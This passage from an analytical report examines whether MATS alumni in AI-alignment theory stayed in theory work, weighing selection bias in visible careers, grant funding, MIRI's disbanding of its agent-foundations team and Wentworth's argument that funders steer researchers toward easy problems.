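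| What counts as staying | Known to have stayed | Known to have left | Unknown | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory only | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0–67% |
| Any technical alignment research | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11–78% |
| AI safety, including policy and field-building | 3 | 0 | 6 | 33–100% |

Two of the three known scholars, Larsen and Kidd, have left the field if it includes only technical alignment. Nobody is known to have left the field in its broadest sense.

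### The people who are missing

The nine named scholars are only some of those in the theory streams. Wentworth had at least six scholars in summer 2022 if he had at least two teams, Kosoy had at least four over two winters, the pilot had five, and Treutlein is one more. That makes at least 16 people. No current job is known for 13 of them, so as many as 81% could still be in theory.

The true number of theory scholars is probably higher. If theory mentors had taken an average share of the places in the first five cohorts, they would have had about 50 scholars, though they may have had fewer because some empirical mentors had very large groups. With 50 scholars, the three known careers would cover only 6% of them, and the share still in theory could be anywhere from 0% to 94%.

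LessWrong's list includes more people who may have been theory scholars. It gives the topic and date of each post but not the mentor, so the last column below shows only which theory mentors were available, based on the known mentor lists. Any of these people could have had an empirical mentor instead.

| Author | Subject of the post | Date | Theory mentors at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Fowler | Natural modularity | June 2022 | Wentworth, Hubinger |
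| Matthias Mayer | The structure of computational systems | September 2022 | Wentworth, Hubinger |
| Magdalena Wache | Factored sets | December 2022 | Wentworth, Kosoy, Soares, Hebbar, Clifton |
| mattmacdermott | Models of agency | February 2023 | The same five |
| Martín Soto | Counterfactuals | March 2023 | The same five |
| ViktoriaMalyasova | Fixed points in population games | March 2023 | The same five |
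| SCP | Incomplete preferences | August 2023 | Wentworth, Clifton, Hebbar |

Adding these seven people, whose jobs are unknown, would bring the count to 16, and again up to 81% could be doing theory work. Confirming their streams is worthwhile, but until their jobs are known, including them would only widen the range of possible percentages.

### Why the visible careers mislead

The three people whose jobs are known are all easy to find. Kidd runs MATS, and Larsen and Treutlein are among the 13 alumni on its home page. A program naturally features people whose careers reflect well on it, and those 13 include the heads of Timaeus and Apollo Research and three Anthropic employees. All 13 appear to work in or close to AI safety. If MATS had picked them at random from a group in which 80% worked in the field, the figure it gave on the same page, there would have been only about a one in eighteen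 chance that all 13 did.

Few theorists appear on that page. Four of the 13 had Hubinger as their mentor, and Larsen is the only one with a connection to Wentworth or Soares. None of the 13 mentions Kosoy or describes a current job in agent foundations. Hoogland comes closest, since his organization's research includes the mathematics of learning, but his stream and his current work are both borderline.

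A list like this can undercount the scholars who stayed in theory, because someone who works alone on a grant has no employer to put up a staff page. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten scholars are still proving theorems and ten have moved to AI companies or founded organizations. If one in ten of the theorists has a public profile and half of the others do, a search would find one theorist and five people who left. The share in theory would appear to be 17%, when it is really 50%.

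People who left AI safety are probably even harder to find, because neither MATS nor their new employer has much reason to mention the program. So the zero in the "Outside AI safety" column is weak evidence that nobody left. For the same reason, adding the missing people could lower the share of scholars working in theory as easily as raise it.

The one-year figures probably have the opposite bias, because they depend on publications, and someone who publishes a theorem is easier to find than someone who takes an ordinary software job. Both theorists at that date were counted because of a paper. So the apparent decline between one year and 2026 may come partly from using publications for one date and job profiles for the other.

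### Cohorts too recent to count

The autumn 2026 cohort is still in its main program, so its scholars' current occupation is MATS, and what they will do afterwards is not yet known. MATS says it admits over 80% of fellows to the extension. A scholar who takes the full twelve months will finish around December 2027, so their one-year check would come in late 2028.

The summer 2026 cohort finished only in August, and some of its members will also be on extensions. Counting either cohort now would inflate the share of scholars working on theory, because some, such as those in Abram Demski's stream, are still being paid to do it.

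## Why alumni stayed, moved or left

All three theory scholars whose current jobs are known have left theory, one for forecasting, one for management and one for experiments. They may have left because theory pays badly, because they stopped believing anyone could finish it in time, or because their mentors moved to other work. Or they may never have settled on theory. The dates of their moves, comments from mentors and employers, and the anonymous written answers to MATS's 2024 survey help to test these explanations.

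### Money after the program

The extension is usually a scholar's first chance to keep working for pay. It lasts six to twelve months, and MATS says that in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied.

In spring 2024 the extension lasted only four months, from April to July, and MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a strong research plan and their own grant, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. hannagabor may have been one of the 36, since Kosoy's second group of scholars had just finished the main program and hannagabor's post on haggling came out in May.

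About 75% of the extension scholars published a paper, forum post, codebase or other work. MATS gives 57% both as the share of all scholars with a peer-reviewed paper and as the share of published scholars whose work a conference accepted. Under the second definition, about 43% of all the extension scholars would have had work accepted. Many scholars planned around conference deadlines, including one on May 22, about seven weeks after the extension began. That schedule is better suited to finishing an experiment already under way than to looking for a proof that may not exist.

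About five months after the extension, 18 of the scholars told MATS what they were doing. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programs, and three had no paid position. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had aimed for a job at a leading AI company and got one, though one person had taken a technical job outside safety at such a company. Most scholars in that cohort did empirical research, so that kind of work didn't reliably lead to a job in 2024 either.

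Some alumni who answered the 2024 survey found living on grants hard. One had applied for safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Neither said what kind of research they did, so their answers show that living on grants can drive people out of alignment research, but not that it drives out theorists in particular.

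### Who pays theorists

Apart from grants, theorists have had a few sources of income, including the Alignment Research Center and Kosoy's group, CORAL, which spent about $400,000 in a year on two researchers. MIRI, which originated the agent-foundations agenda, employed a team to work on it until 2024. Universities can offer several years of security, and Treutlein's theorems on honest forecasting came out after he had started a doctorate.

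That year, MIRI announced that the team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

MIRI wasn't short of money. In its end-of-year report, MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million that year and $6.5 to $7 million the next, and to have $16 million left at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. A group with CORAL's budget would have cost about 7% of what MIRI spent in 2024. MIRI could probably have kept a small theory team if its leaders had wanted one.

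Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and hadn't found funding. MIRI's decision, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He opened a Patreon account so that supporters could pay him every month. The highest tier he offered at first was apparently $50, so he would need 100 people at that tier to match the $5,000 a month that MATS now pays a fellow.

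Demski still planned to stay in agent foundations, partly because several people inside and outside MIRI had told him he should. Two years later he was mentoring MATS fellows in the subject. Losing his salary didn't push him out of theory, but he had a long record and readers who were willing to pay him, which a scholar with one unfinished proof doesn't have.

Experimenters seem to have had better prospects than theorists by 2026. MATS tells applicants to its large empirical stream that its participants often find long-term jobs in safety research, for example at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. It also says they frequently get funding to finish their projects. It makes no similar claim for Demski's stream or the Alignment Research Center's. Kosoy canceled her 2025 theory program for lack of money, and her appeal for a third researcher's salary raised nothing. This comparison rests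 on a handful of cases and on MATS's own advertising. Other employers may well have been hiring theorists, and a count of vacancies would be much better evidence.

### Is there still time?

MIRI said it parted with its theorists because its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become more pessimistic about getting significant results from such work soon enough to matter.

A new forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can change what someone should work on, even if their opinion of the research stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory takes ten years to develop and an experiment takes two. A researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that powerful AI is more than ten years away and a 95% chance that it is more than two years away. The theory is the better choice if its results are worth more than about 1.6 times as much as the experiment's (0.95 ÷ 0.6). If those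 chances fall to 20% and 80%, the theory's results have to be worth more than four times as much as the experiment's.

More time wouldn't have resolved all of Soares and Yudkowsky's doubts. In a strategy update from the same year, MIRI reported that both thought humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. In an undated statement from before the team left, MIRI also said its research leaders saw no line of research promising enough for a large bet.

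Readers of the announcement disagreed about what followed from this. MIRI was campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, and one reader asked why it wouldn't fund research on the problems a halt would give people time to solve. A MIRI employee replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope for agent foundations. Another reader thought theory might matter even if time was short, because AI systems may soon speed up research, and it would help to have theoretical work ready for them. That reader had first opposed the split but came to think the theorists would be better off with their own organization.

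MATS's best-known agent-foundations alumni at MIRI worked in a separate group from the agent-foundations team, and the dates show that the closure didn't drive them out. According to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023), their group began in September 2022 with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. Thomas Larsen and James Lucassen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen came a little later. Soares mentored them loosely, and Kwa says they spent about four hours a day with him for one week in every six. In spring 2024, Kidd wrote about the group's research as if it had already ended, and the agent-foundations team left at the end of June.

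But MIRI's doubts may have affected Larsen and Gillen earlier. MIRI says it had scaled back its plans for alignment research while reconsidering its strategy in 2021 and 2022, so its leaders had already lowered their hopes when the two joined.

Kwa went down to quarter time after March 2023 and left that September. A reader who disagreed with much of his account of the experience still told Kwa it was reasonable to prefer concrete problems "if deconfusion work didn't seem that useful to you". Deconfusion means working out what basic concepts such as "agent" or "goal" should mean. Doubt about its usefulness concerns the research itself and could arise however much time was left.

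None of the career plans that MATS published from its 2024 survey mentions a shorter forecast of the time until powerful AI as a reason for changing direction. This is weak evidence against the idea that shorter forecasts led scholars to leave theory, because MATS asked people to spend no more than five minutes on the question and didn't ask about forecasts. From early on, MATS's managers also expected powerful AI fairly soon. In 2023, MATS argued that careful, step-by-step research suited a world with more time, and that shorter forecasts made its approach of supporting many projects at once more important. A scholar who accepted that argument on arrival would need some other reason to leave theory later.

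### Mentors and employers who moved

Evan Hubinger was at MIRI when he mentored the pilot, and by 2024 he led a team at Anthropic. The team studies "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. One respondent to the 2024 survey planned to pause a doctorate and join the team in June. This person wanted to do useful work that could inform safety policies, and also hoped to gain engineering experience, improve their career prospects and save money.

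Treutlein, who was Hubinger's scholar and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, fits the explanation well. He may be the anonymous respondent, in which case the two count as one case. The respondent was also leaving a doctorate, not unemployment, and gave several reasons. A mentor who moves to a company can offer a former scholar a job, a salary and a new research subject together, and the survey can't separate their effects.

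The other known cases fit this pattern less well. Kidd was also Hubinger's scholar but didn't follow him. Larsen left theory after working with Wentworth, who kept doing it. Soares turned from research to public communication, and Larsen went into political advocacy, but it's unclear which of them moved first.

Barnett's case shows that an employer's change of plan can have the same effect as a mentor's. Kidd said he wished the group's research had continued, but he was also excited about technical governance, which Barnett and another alumna, Lisa Thiergart, were exploring at MIRI. MIRI was building up its governance and communications teams that year. When its leaders changed their minds about theory, the available jobs changed too, so someone who still believed in theory might have had to move anyway.

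Kidd was responding to a reader who wanted MATS to support much more governance work. He agreed that many safety projects were moving toward governance, and called the new government AI safety institutes "wonderful". He thought these alumni had found another useful job rather than failed at research. One survey respondent gave a similar reason for considering governance, saying the field badly needed people with technical knowledge.

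### People who hadn't decided

Larsen already had broad interests as a scholar, so he may never have planned to stay in theory. Kidd moved so soon after the pilot that a long struggle with grants can't explain it. Both careers fit the idea that some scholars were still deciding what to work on.

One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they would finish their current project and then decide whether to stay in technical research. The alternatives included grant-making, which Larsen now does alongside forecasting, and helping to run a program like MATS, as Kidd does.

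The extension scholars of 2024 were also unsure, even after about six months in the program. Of the 16 who filled in a survey as the extension ended, about half rated their certainty about their plans between 3 and 6 out of 10. At least 60% were unsure about their direction, for example whether to do a doctorate or which research agenda was most promising.

Being undecided can also lead people toward theory, as it did for the trainee in Wentworth's winter workshops who found they preferred it. If scholars tried theory because they were unsure about it, some would leave even if it paid well and they had plenty of time. This explanation is hard to disprove, though, because almost anyone who changes jobs can be called undecided afterwards. The best test would be to check what scholars wrote about their plans in their applications, which MATS has but hasn't made public.

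### Wentworth's streetlight

Wentworth blames a process that could leave the field without theorists even if none of them changed their minds. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy to work on, like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two new graduates who enter MATS or a similar program. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why this is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AIs. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

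A few rounds of this are enough to change a field. As an invented example, suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and every six months funders renew 30% of the first group and 80% of the second. After three rounds, one or two people are left on hard problems (50 × 0.3³ = 1.35) and about 26 on easy ones (50 × 0.8³ = 25.6). The share of people working on hard problems has fallen from half to 5%. Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

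He also offers a psychological explanation, that a newcomer who notices a deep difficulty and can't see where to start turns to something easier almost by reflex, then finds a justification. One survey respondent with ten project ideas planned to begin with the "quicker, tractable ones", which looks like an example, though they also especially wanted projects that connected with other people's work, so that their results wouldn't be forgotten. An outsider can't tell whether someone chose a project for a good reason like this or to avoid a harder problem.

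Some replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* support its argument about funding. A junior researcher said that short grants had kept them focused on publishing papers for longer than they thought wise. Another commenter said they had worked on the hard version of the problem for months at a time, alone and unfunded, and burned out each time. A commenter defending MATS conceded that scholars shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and proposed funding some of them for one or two years without conditions.

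Wentworth's account of recruitment is weaker. He thinks that making progress takes roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that university clubs mostly supply ordinary undergraduates. Someone on MATS's side replied that only about 20% of scholars in the last four or so programs had been undergraduates. This corrects the facts, but much of his argument still holds, because MATS had said in 2023 that only about 10% of its scholars were postdocs.

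The best reply is that nobody knows which hard problems are important. One reader pointed out that the lists of core problems Wentworth relies on all differ, and that Paul Christiano once published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. If theorists disagree this much, most of them must be wrong about something important, and a stubborn one may spend years on an irrelevant problem. The same reader guessed that such stubbornness had historically done as much damage as choosing problems because they are easy. Someone like Alice, who leaves when she sees no way forward, may be making the right decision.

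Another critic, apparently Leo Gao, who was a MATS mentor in 2022, argued that progress often comes indirectly. For years, some language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem, but they turned out to be a large part of the answer. He thought interpretability might do the same for alignment. Wentworth largely agreed, and said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time.

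Given that concession, a theorist who moves to interpretability hasn't necessarily moved to an easy problem, even by Wentworth's standards, though they have left theory by this report's definition. The alumnus who wanted to break neural networks into parts saw interpretability as a step toward agent foundations.

Kosoy apparently replied too, and blamed MIRI's influence. She argued that when MIRI gave up, many people concluded that all similar approaches were doomed, and that MIRI's extreme pessimism made them less motivated. If she is right, some people left theory because they deferred to MIRI's judgment. She thinks the broad aims of agent foundations are essential to any serious attempt at alignment.

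### What would have happened without MATS

Alumni's guesses about what they would have done without the program are the closest thing to a comparison group. One respondent said they would probably have spent more time learning to code, but would also have spent some time on agent foundations later, so MATS had probably not reduced their coding time overall. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that MATS had changed their path for the better.

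Such guesses can't show whether theorists from MATS leave theory more often than others do. If six in ten leave within three years, the program may have discouraged them, or it may have kept some who would otherwise have left sooner. To find out, someone would have to follow similar theorists who never attended and compare the two groups. It would also help to know how many of MATS's experimenters went into governance or management, since a similar rate would suggest that the cause wasn't specific to theory.

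MATS could start by comparing the summer 2026 applicants who narrowly got an offer with those on the waiting list, since people near the cutoff were probably similar. But few of them applied to theory streams, and small groups can differ by chance. If half of all theorists stay in theory whether or not they attend MATS, the number who stay will still differ by two or more between two groups of ten about half the time.

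The effect of money would be easier to test. A funder could choose 40 theorists it was willing to support, then randomly give half of them two years of funding and the other half six months. If both groups left theory at the same rate, short grants would no longer be a convincing explanation for why theorists leave.
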